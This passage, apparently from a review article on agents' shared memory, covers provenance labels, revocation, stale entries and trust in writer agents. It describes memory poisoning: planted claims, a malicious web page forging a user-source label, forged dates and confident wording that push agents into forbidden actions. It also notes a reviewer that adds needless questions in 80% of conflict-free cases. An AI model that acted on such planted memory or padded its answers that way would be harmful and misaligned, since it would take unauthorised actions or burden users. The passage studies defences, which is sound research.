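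To keep models from avoiding the problem by leaving the claim out, Zhan and colleagues also marked the claim in the conversation and told the model to store it. Compared with the same instructions without the mark, this raised the share of unendorsed claims in memory from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the share with wrongly raised authority from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they added an instruction to preserve who had said something, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, the share with wrongly raised authority fell to 9.9%, although the models still kept 82.5% of the claims. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed "The user's home city is Asterhaven" to "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven".

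Developers can add such an instruction with almost no effort, but how well it works depends on the model. Even with the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the authority of 0.6% of the claims, and GPT-5.4 mini raised the authority of 29.7%.

### From a stored line to a forbidden action

In a separate test, the researchers gave seven models a prepared memory and the later task, then checked whether each model began with the action that depended on the claim. That action was required if the user had stated the claim and forbidden if the claim was unendorsed.

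| What the agent receives | Takes the action when forbidden | Takes the action when required |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim labelled *Unendorsed* in every case | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

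An agent that sees only the claim gets exactly the same text in both cases, so no model could have told them apart, and the two figures in the first row had to be nearly equal. The 50.3% therefore measures how readily these models act on a memory of unknown origin. The general warning made them more cautious but no better at telling the cases apart.

Correct labels worked much better than naming the source in a sentence. This may be partly because only the prompt with labels explained what each label permits, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the explanation. Labels also work only if the model follows them. GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases despite a correct label, and in 13.4% when the wording also named the source.

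A real system has to assign the labels itself. In the full version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, and Qwen3.7-Max picked the message in the conversation that best supported each one. A short program then labeled the memory *Authorized* if that message came from the user, *Attested* if it came from the assistant and *Unendorsed* if it was a tool result. Gemini later acted on the memories. The predicted labels reduced the number of cases in which it took the forbidden action from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to zero. On the 70 pairs that the researchers had not used to choose the models or develop the test, the number fell from 10 to zero.

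This is a strong result, but 350 cases built from 50 conversations can't establish that the true rate is zero. If each conversation counts as only one independent observation, the data are still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

The agent also completed only about 40% of the legitimate tasks, with or without labels. Labels couldn't restore the 94 of 350 user-stated claims that had never reached the memory, and the agent often failed even when the claim was there. The scoring was strict, since only the first action counted and an agent that asked the user for the missing detail failed the task. Even so, an agent with such labels would be safer but still need a lot of help.

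### What a provenance record contains

Since an agent can't work out an entry's source from its wording, the software has to record the source when the entry is written. In MAP-Graph, the system by Wang and colleagues that separates retrieval from authorisation, an entry has seven fields:

*m* = (*id*, *c*, *o*, *v*, *d*, ℓ, η)

Here *id* is the entry's identifier, *c* its content, *o* the agent that owns it, *v* its visibility, ℓ an optional trust label and η any other metadata. The most important field for tracing a claim is *d*, which lists the identifiers of the sources and earlier entries this one draws on. In the retailer's memory, the April summary would list the March note as its parent, and the March note would list the supplier's help page. Software can follow these links from the summary back to the help page, even though the summary's text doesn't mention that page.

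The links form a graph, which also records the agents, tools and actions involved. When an agent writes an entry, MAP-Graph lists as its parents everything the agent had retrieved and every source visible to the agent. Only agents that had access to all the restricted material can read the new entry. A summary of a private note therefore doesn't become public just because it has a new author.

Such a list only approximates what an entry depends on. *MemShift* (2026) makes this point about withdrawing consent, which requires knowing everything a derived entry depends on. The system may know only what the agent read, and an agent may read ten notes but use two. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' work, similarly distinguishes influence from support. A false memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it.

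MAP-Graph uses the links to calculate a score for each entry that the agent is allowed to read:

ρ = *S* × *I* × *F* × *P* × *V* × *A*

*S* is the trust in the least trusted source, and *I* is a penalty for untrusted, private or revoked material among the entry's ancestors. *F* falls as agents rewrite the claim, and *P* is 1 if the agent may read the entry and 0 if not. *V* is a small bonus for highly trusted ancestors, and *A* is the writer's reliability, normally 0.95. The software limits the result to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the entry's similarity to the query to decide which entries to return.

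Suppose the supplier's help page has a trust of 0.80. With the constants that Wang and colleagues chose, the April summary scores

0.80 × 1 × 0.87 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66

Before an action, MAP-Graph compares the score with a threshold of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action or 0.85 for a high-risk one. The summary's score would be high enough for sending back a delivery, but not for deleting receipts. If someone revoked the help page, *I* would fall to 0.15 and the score to about 0.10.

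If the summary had lost its links, however, the software would find no revoked ancestor. It assigns a default trust of 0.80 to entries without a recorded source, so the summary would score about 0.68, slightly higher than when its record was complete and the page was valid. Developers who adopt such a scheme should set a much lower default, or losing the record will raise a bad entry's score.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research assistance. They compared it with a version that had the same information about each entry but no links to its parents. That version let the agent take a forbidden action in 36.4% of tasks with planted content and act on revoked material in 39.3% of tasks with a revocation. With the links, both rates were zero. Over all tasks, unsafe actions fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, and the agents still went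 ahead in 90.2% of the tasks where nothing was wrong.

The overall success rate of 95.0% overstates how well the system chose its responses. When an action was not allowed, any safe response counted as a success, whether the system blocked the action or asked for a further check. It chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of tasks. In the group that tested how well it judged the risk of an action, it wrongly allowed 41 of 450. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and gave each one explicit fields for trust, risk and revocation that MAP-Graph's rules could read directly. A retailer would first have to obtain that information. The main test used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and cleared the memory after every task, so it doesn't show how reliable the records remain over months.

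### A test on a live service

Margalit and colleagues tested provenance in MemClaw, a commercial shared-memory service. Most of them work for Caura.ai, the company that makes it. They acknowledge that they were evaluating their own product and had no competing system for comparison.

Their test program wrote 50 chains of four entries about invented technical incidents: an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check of the remedy. Each entry after the first included the identifier of the entry before it. The program traced all 50 chains from the last entry back to the first, finding the correct writer at every step, in about 1.2 seconds per chain. Because the program supplied correct links, the result shows that the service preserves a provenance record but leaves open whether agents would create a correct one. Earlier runs lost some chains because the program exceeded the service's limit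 of ten writes per second and the service rejected entries in the middle of a chain.

When an agent requested an entry by its identifier, the service worked out which agent was asking but ignored this information, so agents could read entries that belonged to other teams. The company fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 forbidden requests failed in a new test. The fault matters for provenance because agents trace a claim to its source by requesting linked entries by identifier. The service now reports forbidden entries as not found. This protects confidential material, but an agent tracing a claim can no longer tell whether a source is restricted or lost.

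MemClaw also sometimes rejected corrections because it filters out near-duplicates, and "the limit is 30 days" looks almost the same as "the limit is 14 days". The filter ran before the component that detects contradictions, which therefore never checked the rejected entries. In a test of contradictory facts, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes, though partly because of the test's repetitive wording. In all 90 test cases where it accepted both versions of a fact, it correctly marked the older one as outdated.

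### How revoking a source reaches the entries derived from it

If the supplier tells the retailer that its help page was wrong, correcting the March note isn't enough, because the same claim is in the April summary, the list of frequent questions, and perhaps an agent's instructions. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the software has to find everything derived from the source, mark it invalid, remove cached copies, and rebuild what remains from sources that are still permitted. The rebuilt list of frequent questions would keep a line that came from the signed contract.

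MAP-Graph does part of this. When someone revokes a source, the software removes all agents' access to it and immediately updates the entries that refer to it directly. It finds more distant descendants when it next calculates their trust. It keeps the affected entries so people can later see what went wrong, but doesn't allow any high-risk action to rely on them.

When a source is revoked, software can remove the information derived from it only where links show which entries came from that source. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that deleting a source can leave information behind in derived entries, from which a model can recover what the source said. When the software also deleted the entries linked to the source, the model recovered nothing. But the test had a complete record of every link, and the paper calls the result an idealised upper bound. In practice, as *Always-On Agents* points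 out, a fact may also exist in logs, cached prompts and learned procedures, and a system that condenses its history without keeping links has lost the record it would need to find what to delete. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, considers it an open question how reliably current systems extend a deletion to derived entries.

Marking an entry as revoked has no effect if the software ignores the mark during retrieval. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with an old policy that permitted a harmful action, such as exporting personal data to outside vendors, and a newer policy that prohibited it. Nine models then had to choose an action in nine such scenarios.

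Two set-ups returned the old policy despite having marked it as revoked. One was Graphiti with its normal settings, and the other was Mem0 after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, possibly because the old policies had more absolute wording. The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling them to disregard outdated facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because nothing in the text they received showed which policy was outdated. When the store withheld revoked entries, the agents took no unsafe actions in another 1,620 trials.

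Checking the source alone would not have helped, because the old policy did come from the organisation. An agent also needs to know whether the source's authorisation still holds when it reads the entry.

The researchers had themselves written the revocation mark into these stores where the system allowed it. When they instead gave the systems ordinary text announcing the change, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass the mark on to the applications that used it. So if a manager writes "the old policy no longer applies" in a message, the memory may not treat the policy as revoked.

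### Where labels and records can mislead

In the full AuthMem-Bench test, automatic labels gave 0.6% of the 4,453 memories too much authority. None of these errors led to a forbidden action, but the same error rate in a large company's memory could affect many important entries.

Someone can also forge a label. Zhan and colleagues assumed that attackers could plant claims but not change the record of who had said them. That assumption is reasonable if software fills in the record, but less so if the agent writes it as part of its note, because a malicious web page could include an instruction to name the user as the source. MemClaw takes the writer's identity from the login credentials and discards any identity the agent supplies. This shows which agent wrote an entry, but the agent could still misstate where it got the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works and found that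 few reported records that would reveal later tampering.

Confident wording may influence an agent more than a correct source does. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents gave someone access because a memory confidently stated that she was an administrator, when she was only allowed to view files. The agents responded to this wording regardless of the source. Keeping the original wording and source helps when consolidation would otherwise remove an expression of doubt, but an attacker can write confidently from the start. The paper concludes that no important decision should rest on a single memory, and that only a second source lets an agent tell true claims from false ones.

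A single source label can also be too coarse for a memory that combines several sources. Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to clear out old receipts, and a supplier's newsletter recommends keeping them for 90 days. A summary might combine these into "delete receipts after 90 days". The manager authorised the clearing out but never chose the number. In AuthMem-Bench, a user's support for part of a claim doesn't authorise a value that came from elsewhere. But a system that assigns one source to each memory has to label this one with either the manager or the newsletter. Storing the request and the recommendation as separate entries would avoid this, though another agent could still combine them in a later summary.

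The cautious alternative is to give a mixed entry the least permissive label among its sources. Zhan and colleagues tested a broad version of this rule, which gave every memory from a conversation the least permissive label found anywhere in that conversation. This stopped nearly all forbidden actions, but also nearly all legitimate ones (fourth row of the table above). In the full test, the agent completed no legitimate tasks, the same as with no memory. MAP-Graph's access rule has a similar drawback. If a summary combines a note restricted to the buying team with one restricted to the finance team, only the summary's writer can read it. The rule works better when entries are short and their links are precise, because one restricted source then affects fewer entries.

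Finally, knowing the source of a claim doesn't make the claim true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that is still authentic and traceable after someone has cancelled the booking. A claim can also be wrong when its source has the authority to make it. The finance manager is entitled to set the period for keeping receipts, but may have misread how long the law requires. An agent that follows the rule would then delete records the retailer still needs, even though all the labels and links are correct.

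## How well do agents handle entries that have gone out of date?

An entry can have a complete record of its source and still be out of date. Suppose that in May the supplier shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, and the buying agent adds the new limit to the shared memory. A search in June may still retrieve the March note with the old limit. If the returns agent gets both limits, it may follow the old one. It may also accept the new limit but continue with a plan that only worked under the old one, such as sending faulty goods back once a month. Researchers have tested these failures separately, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

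### When the memory returns the old value

A question about the supplier's return period matches the March note and the May note about equally well, so similarity search may put the older one first. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured how often this happens, using 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The versions of each fact entered the store in chronological order, with the year recorded separately from the text. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions.

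A simple fix is to put the more recent of the two closest matches first. With this change, the current version came first for 92.5% of the questions, up from 46.4%. But when Murshed gave the top five results, without dates, to two language models, only one answered more accurately. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, while that of the smaller Qwen2.5 14B fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

The repair can lower accuracy because it only reorders the results and leaves the old version among them. A model given no dates cannot reliably identify which of two contradictory statements is current, and Qwen apparently tended to choose the one that came last. The repair lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.9 points compared with plain similarity search, but raised it by 13.9 points when Murshed reversed the order of the same results.

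A further comparison isolates the effect of the leftover versions. Two stores returned the same current statement in first place for each of the 468 questions. One had kept all the older versions, which filled some of the other four places, and the other had overwritten them.

| Store | Current version first | Old and current both in top five | Correct answers without dates (Qwen / GLM) | Correct answers with dates (Qwen / GLM) |
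|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, plain similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Same, with the newer of the two best matches first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Keeps everything, matches names in the question | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% / 68.4% | 98.3% / 95.7% |
| Overwrites old versions, matches names in the question | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% / 97.9% | 98.3% / 97.2% |

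When entries had no dates, overwriting old ones raised Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5. A developer who measured only whether the right entry came first would have rated the last two stores as equally good. Showing the models the year of each statement closed nearly all of the gap, so a store can keep old entries if it also passes on reliable dates.

Overwriting also requires the software to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. Matching exact names put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. With matching by similarity, which is common in memory products, the share fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Approximate name matching did best among the methods that had no list of short forms, at 83.1%, provided the software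 applied it to the questions as well as the stored statements. A retailer could avoid much of this guesswork by giving each supplier a fixed identifier.

Commercial memory systems have ways to replace old facts, but the model reading the memory doesn't always benefit from them. On 150 of the facts, Graphiti correctly detected 157 of 179 replacements and marked the old versions as invalid. Its default search then didn't use those marks, the same fault that let revoked policies through in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Qwen answered 59.3% of the questions correctly from the default results and 89.3% when valid entries came first. A newer release of Mem0 no longer had the step that compares an incoming memory with stored ones, and neither release that Murshed tested returned the dates a model would need to resolve contradictions between memories itself.

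### When the agent follows the old value despite better evidence

Murshed's test without dates gave the models no evidence of which statement was current. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested agents that did have current evidence. They wrote 300 short scenarios, each with three possible actions, and divided them into two suites.

In the Benefit suite, the agent needs a stored fact to do the task, such as the user's usual airline, and has no other source for it. When the stored airline was out of date, the models still chose it in 92% to 100% of cases. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the text suggested that the note was old.

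The Safety suite also gives the models the current evidence. For example, a calendar entry gives the meeting room as Room B, while an old note says Room A. Without the note, the models almost always chose Room B. With a plain stale note, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the old value 19% of the time, and the three larger ones never did. The models followed the note more often when the researchers made it look more convincing, in particular by giving it a newer date. At the most convincing level, models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters followed it in 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of cases, respectively.

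To find out which features were responsible, Hu and Ramachandran varied four of them independently. The note could have a label identifying it as a note or no label, a date older or newer than the current evidence, a plain or an official-sounding source, and a place before or after the current evidence. That gives 16 combinations for each scenario. The effect of a feature is the average reliance on the stale note in the eight combinations with it, minus the average in the eight without it:

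| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 points | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Newer date than the current evidence | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date had by far the largest effect on the two larger models. A date one day newer was enough, and a longer gap added little. In a separate test, these models read the dates correctly, which probably explains why they were easier to mislead. Preferring a newer record is usually sensible, although a model that ignores dates can't be fooled by a false date.

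Someone could forge an entry's date, but the date can also become misleading by accident. If the memory records only the date of the last edit, a routine clean-up in June could make the old 30-day limit look newer than the 14-day limit from May.

Accurate dates and sources helped every model in a further test. When the models read the old and current values unlabeled, they were right 37% to 49% of the time. Adding each item's source and date raised this to 79% and 72% for the two smaller models, and to 90% and 95% for the two larger ones. Removing the stale item beforehand raised accuracy to 95% for the smallest model and 100% for the others. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them rely more on the stale item.

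The main series consisted of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so these percentages do not describe frontier models. Three Llama models of similar size showed some of the same effects, though not the reversal in the last row of the table. The "calendar" was text in a fixed prompt, and no model could query it again. The problem also extends beyond memory, since the three smaller Qwen models trusted a stale item even more when the researchers presented it as a document.

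Frontier models can still get the current state wrong when they have to reconstruct it. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), models read a long record of operations that built on one another and had to name the current occupant of a slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Claude named an earlier occupant in 13 cases and reached the output limit without answering in the other nine. Both models got all 40 right when they received a snapshot of the current state instead. They had no tools, and an agent that could run a program to process the record might have done much better.

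### When the agent misses what follows from a change

Many changes are never recorded explicitly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant that knows both shouldn't suggest cycling to work that week.

Their test contains 400 such scenarios in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the two remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland (Type I). In the other half, the agent has to work out that a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg (Type II). Each scenario comes with three questions:

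- *Recognition* asks directly whether the old information still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- *False premise* takes the old information for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- *Planning* mentions neither remark but depends on the change, for example by asking for a commuting plan for the week.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the plain models that read the whole history, at 55.2% overall. It recognised 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but rejected the outdated premise in only 30% of those scenarios. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall.

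Agents often failed even when they had found the new information. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, retrieved it for 67.8% of the planning questions. Even then, 78.6% of the answers failed. When new information arrived, the three entries LightMem recalled included the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

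Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which looks for affected entries as soon as new information arrives. It also searches related topics, so if a user reports a broken leg, it checks entries about commuting. A model then decides whether to keep each entry, replace it, mark it as stale, or record that the current value is unknown. With this memory, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises, while planning remained weak.

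A newer result is better at planning. In August 2026, Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, reached 73.6% with a system called StateAuditor, which reviews an answer before the user sees it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the answers and scored 39.5% with retrieval alone. The two numbers in each cell below are for Type I and Type II:

| System | Recognition | False premise | Planning | Overall |
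|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, retrieval only | 62% / 29% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 49% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with StateAuditor | 80% / 63% | 81% / 62% | 81% / 76% | 73.6% |

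The systems use different models, and a different judge scored the last two rows, although the original judge gave StateAuditor almost the same score. Sun and He also report 87.9% for a version in which the reviewer saw all three questions about a scenario together, so it could learn of the change from the direct question. They treat this figure as an upper bound.

StateAuditor's improvement in planning comes from changing the direction of the check. An ordinary fact-checker lists the claims in an answer and compares them with the evidence. But a list of weekend activities in Seattle may never state that the user lives there. Let Dep(*d*) be everything about the user that would change the substance of a draft answer *d* if it were different, and let Said(*d*) be the part that the draft states. Then

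Said(*d*) ⊆ Dep(*d*)

Checking only a draft's stated claims misses everything in Dep(*d*) that is not in Said(*d*). When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in all the false-premise cases, where the question itself contains it, but in only 38% of the planning cases. StateAuditor also lists what has changed in the user's situation and checks whether the draft still fits each change. For the returns agent, that would mean comparing the plan for monthly shipments with the new 14-day limit, even if the plan never mentions a limit.

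Such a reviewer can also interfere when nothing is wrong. The full version triggered a rewrite in 80% of the test cases that had no conflict, mostly to add a question the user didn't need. A restricted version, which only repairs outdated content, did so in 3% of these cases and still scored 72.3% on the main test. The method and its score may not carry over to other tasks, since a harder set of 120 scenarios showed no significant gain.

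Some of the answers the test marks as correct are also debatable. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The answer marked correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could equally be on holiday. If a consequential decision is involved, an agent should ask the user instead of silently replacing the old entry.

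### When an agent returns after an absence

All three failures can occur together when an agent pauses and later rejoins its team. If the returns agent stops in April and resumes in June, its notes describe how things stood in April. It could restore all of them, including the 30-day limit, or discard them all and lose the ones that are still correct.

*TRACE* judges each entry separately instead. It saves a checkpoint when the agent leaves and combines it with the changes recorded during the absence. It first removes entries that someone has explicitly replaced or revoked. A model then searches broadly for events that might undermine the remaining entries, and a second check examines each suspected event alongside the entry it might undermine. Entries that survive must also be permitted, relevant to the agent's role and traceable to a source. Finally, the system selects a set of entries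 that covers the agent's open obligations. If it can't cover them, it blocks the agent's return or starts the agent afresh.

In one test, one agent left, four teammates continued, and the old information was still valid in half of the cases. Across three models, the system kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. Yet with Qwen3.5-122B, agents that discarded all the old information gave slightly more correct answers (96.4%) than agents using the system (94.3%). The agents evidently didn't need the old information much, so the test is better evidence of how well the system sorts it than of how useful it is to keep.

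The benefit also depended on whether the updates were explicit, with no consistent gain where later records plainly replaced earlier ones. On the Type II scenarios from STALE, adapted so that an agent returns partway through, Qwen scored 52.3% overall with the system and 30.0% with the best alternative, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% and 70.3%. In a smaller comparison with Qwen, CUPMem reached 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for this system, but used four times as many tokens, about two million per case. CUPMem does much of its processing when information arrives, so the extra tokens may be easier to justify if several agents later use the same memory.

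In the same smaller comparison, the system's score fell from 73.3% for the shortest absences to 43.3% for the longest, while its token use doubled. An agent that has been away for months may do better to look up its most important facts again than to search a long record for everything that might have affected them.

### Spending a limited number of checks

The methods so far work only if someone has recorded the change. If the supplier changes its help page and no agent looks, every note in the memory may be out of date, even if several of them agree. Only rechecking the source will help, but an agent can't recheck everything. ERRAND, the system by Wu and colleagues that supplied the earlier staleness formula, decides which checks are worth the agent's time.

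When an agent uses an entry in its ordinary work, the outcome shows whether the entry still holds, without a separate check. If an entry says a supplier accepts returns for 30 days, an accepted return on day 20 suggests the limit still holds, while a refusal that mentions 14 days gives the agent the new rule. Because ordinary work tests frequently used entries, the agent can use its limited number of separate checks on the others.

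For each remaining entry, the system estimates the value of a special check:

*V* = min{ *q*ℓ, (1 − *q*)*g* } × *u* × *h* × ξ

The first factor is the earlier formula for the value of resolving a doubt once. *u* is how often the agent uses the entry, *h* how long the answer will remain useful, and ξ a discount that depends on where the check would take place. If the check costs *c* actions, the agent makes it only when

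*V*/*c* > ν

Here ν is how much benefit an action must bring for the agent to take it. It rises when checks use up the budget and falls when there is budget to spare, but never below a minimum, so an agent won't act just because it has budget left.

Suppose two supplier rules each have a 30% chance of being stale, a wrong use costs 10, and withholding a correct rule costs 3. Resolving the doubt is then worth min{3, 2.1} = 2.1 per use. Let the answer stay useful for ten days, with no discount. A rule that the agent uses once a day gives a value of 21, and one that it uses every 20 days gives about 1. At a price of 5 and a cost of one action, the agent would check the first rule and leave the second, even though both are equally doubtful. (These numbers are invented.)

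If a check shows that a fact has changed, the system records a new version and keeps the old one. It can also suspend a doubtful entry so that the agent stops using it. It keeps comparing suspended entries with whatever the agent happens to observe, and can restore one without extra work if the old value returns.

Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in a scripted world of sites, paths and settings that changed without notice. The agent started with 26 entries, all correct, and worked for 2,000 steps. Without any maintenance, it succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that relied on an entry while the entry still held, and in 6.3% after it had changed. The main comparison covers all steps that a check could have affected, with at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps:

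| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| More entries, no checks | 51.2% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| Checks whenever there is doubt | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

Adding more entries did not replace checking the existing ones, and more checking did not guarantee better results. Without a limit, ERRAND stopped checking by itself at 11.0% of steps. The policy that checks at every doubt used 70.7% of its steps for checks and still finished 4.5 points behind ERRAND with its limit. Hiding stale entries helped little, even with perfect knowledge of which ones were stale. That policy succeeded in only 53.8% of steps, because it removed wrong information without finding the right information.

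In one case from the experiment, a fuse specification changed at step 641. The agent that checked whenever it had a doubt last looked at the specification at step 503, so it used the old value at step 720 and the delivery failed. ERRAND's agent came across the new value at step 690 while checking something else nearby, and succeeded.

The advantage is smaller on the steps where the agent used an entry. There, ERRAND succeeded 57.8% of the time and the policy that checks at every doubt 56.0%, so much of the gain came from keeping stale entries out of use. The advantage also depends on good estimates of staleness. Replacing the system's estimates with uncalibrated ones cut success by 13.0 points, which would wipe out its lead. A retailer has no scripted world in which to measure how often suppliers change their rules, so it would have to learn this from the results of past checks. Fixed schedules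 are also risky because the rates of change they assume may be wrong. In a second test world, checking at intervals based on published rates scored 68.3% at first but fell to 46.7% when the real rates differed, while ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

### Overwrite, keep both, or recheck

Overwriting suits a fact that has only one correct value at a time, such as the address for returned goods, if the memory can identify the fact reliably and nobody will need the old value. It removes the old entry, so a later agent can't mistake it for the current one. But the last entry to arrive can contain older information. If the reporting agent files its summary of the March page after the buying agent has recorded the May rule, a store that keeps whatever arrived last will replace the current limit with the outdated one.

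A mistaken overwrite may also be impossible to undo. Murshed rebuilt a published method, ERASE, in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one and can rewrite or delete them. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, Qwen answered 98.0% of the questions correctly. When Qwen made them itself, it also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13.3% of the questions the search results no longer contained any version of the relevant fact.

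Keeping the old version and marking it as invalid is therefore the better default when the history matters or the match is uncertain. The retailer may have to explain why it sent back a delivery after 25 days in April, which was within the limit at the time. Old values can also return, and current products seem to handle such reversals poorly. In *EvalMem* (2026), seven memory systems scored 7.3 points lower on average in a test with changing facts than in an ordinary conversation test, and they scored lowest, at 47.3%, when a change was rolled back. In ERRAND's test, treating every change as permanent lowered the score by 5.0 points.

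The agent doesn't need to read everything in the memory store. For a question about the current rule, the software should return only the valid version, or show both versions with the dates when someone checked the source. It should keep two versions valid if both apply, for example 14 days for electrical goods and 30 for everything else. When a new value arrives, the software should also look for plans and instructions based on the old one, because replacing the limit does not correct the monthly shipments.

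An agent needs to recheck the source when the stored entries can't settle the question, for example because dates are missing, two sources disagree, or the last check is too old for what the agent is about to do. Suppose the returns agent finds only a 30-day limit recorded in March and is about to return goods in June, on day 20. No rule for choosing between entries will reveal that the limit changed in May, so the agent has to open the help page. It should record the date of any such check, even one that finds the limit unchanged.

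## Should trust depend on which agent wrote the entry?

When the returns agent can't open the help page to confirm that a supplier accepts returns on day 20, it can still check the record of the buying agent, which wrote the note, by counting how often its earlier notes on return rules were right. Such a record also helps identify careless agents whose notes read as well as anyone else's.

### Turning outcomes into an estimate

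Suppose *r* of a writer's past claims turned out right and *s* turned out wrong. In Jøsang's subjective logic, the estimated probability that the next claim is right is

(*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

If the base rate *a* is ½, the trust estimate for a new writer starts at 50% and rises to 67% after one correct claim. The 2 in the denominator keeps one correct claim from raising the estimate to 100%.

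Here is an invented record for the buying agent:

| Kind of claim | Right | Wrong | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rules | 18 | 2 | 86% |
| Delivery times | 4 | 6 | 42% |
| Both together | 22 | 8 | 72% |

A reader that used the combined figure of 72% would trust the delivery times far too much and check the return rules more often than necessary. The buying agent may copy return rules from a web page but guess delivery times from old emails, so its success at one is weak evidence of its success at the other. Success rates for very narrow categories are less reliable, though, because each category contains few outcomes. One compromise is to use the combined figure as the base rate for a kind of claim the writer has never made before.

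The estimate describes the writer, so the reader still has to combine it with how plausible the claim was beforehand, using Bayes' rule.

### A memory of who was right

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) avoids fixed categories by measuring how similar tasks are. Its central model chooses between several agents' answers, and its memory stores how well each agent has done instead of what it said.

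The software represents each question as a list of numbers, φ, which stands for the kind of skill the question requires. It also keeps a square table of numbers, *M*, for each agent. Once the correct answer is known, it sets *c* to +1 if the agent was right or −1 if it was wrong, and updates the table:

*M* ← γ*M* + η*c* φφᵀ

The factor γ is below 1 and makes old outcomes fade, while η sets the weight of the new one. For a new question φ′, the agent's score is φ′ᵀ*M*φ′. Multiplying this out gives

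score = η Σ γᵃᵍᵉ *c* (φ · φ′)²

This sum over past questions adds the agent's successes and subtracts its failures, giving more weight to questions that are recent and similar to the current one. "Age" is the number of updates since each question. If the similarity φ · φ′ is 0.9, a past outcome counts for 81% of its value, but at 0.3 it counts for only 9%.

Unlike the estimate from counts, the score isn't divided by the total number of outcomes. If all outcomes had equal weight, an agent with 50 successes and 40 failures would score the same as one with ten successes and no failures. This didn't matter in the experiments, where every agent answered every question. In a shared memory, where some agents write far more than others, the score could favour those that write the most.

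Another table records which agents tend to be right together. For each question, the software subtracts the group's average outcome from each agent's own and multiplies the differences for each pair. If two agents are right and a third is wrong, the link between the first two becomes stronger. If all three are wrong, every difference is zero and the table gains no information, even though a reader would want to be warned about a unanimous mistake.

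The central model can use these records in three ways. It can pick the agent with the best score before any agent answers. It can add up the scores of the agents that gave each answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Or it can judge the answers itself while the software shifts its internal state according to each agent's record, which requires access to the model's internals.

Feng and colleagues used three small models as agents, one each for mathematics, questions about documents, and programming. They then tested the system on six sets of questions from other fields:

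| How the system chooses | Correct answers |
|---|---|
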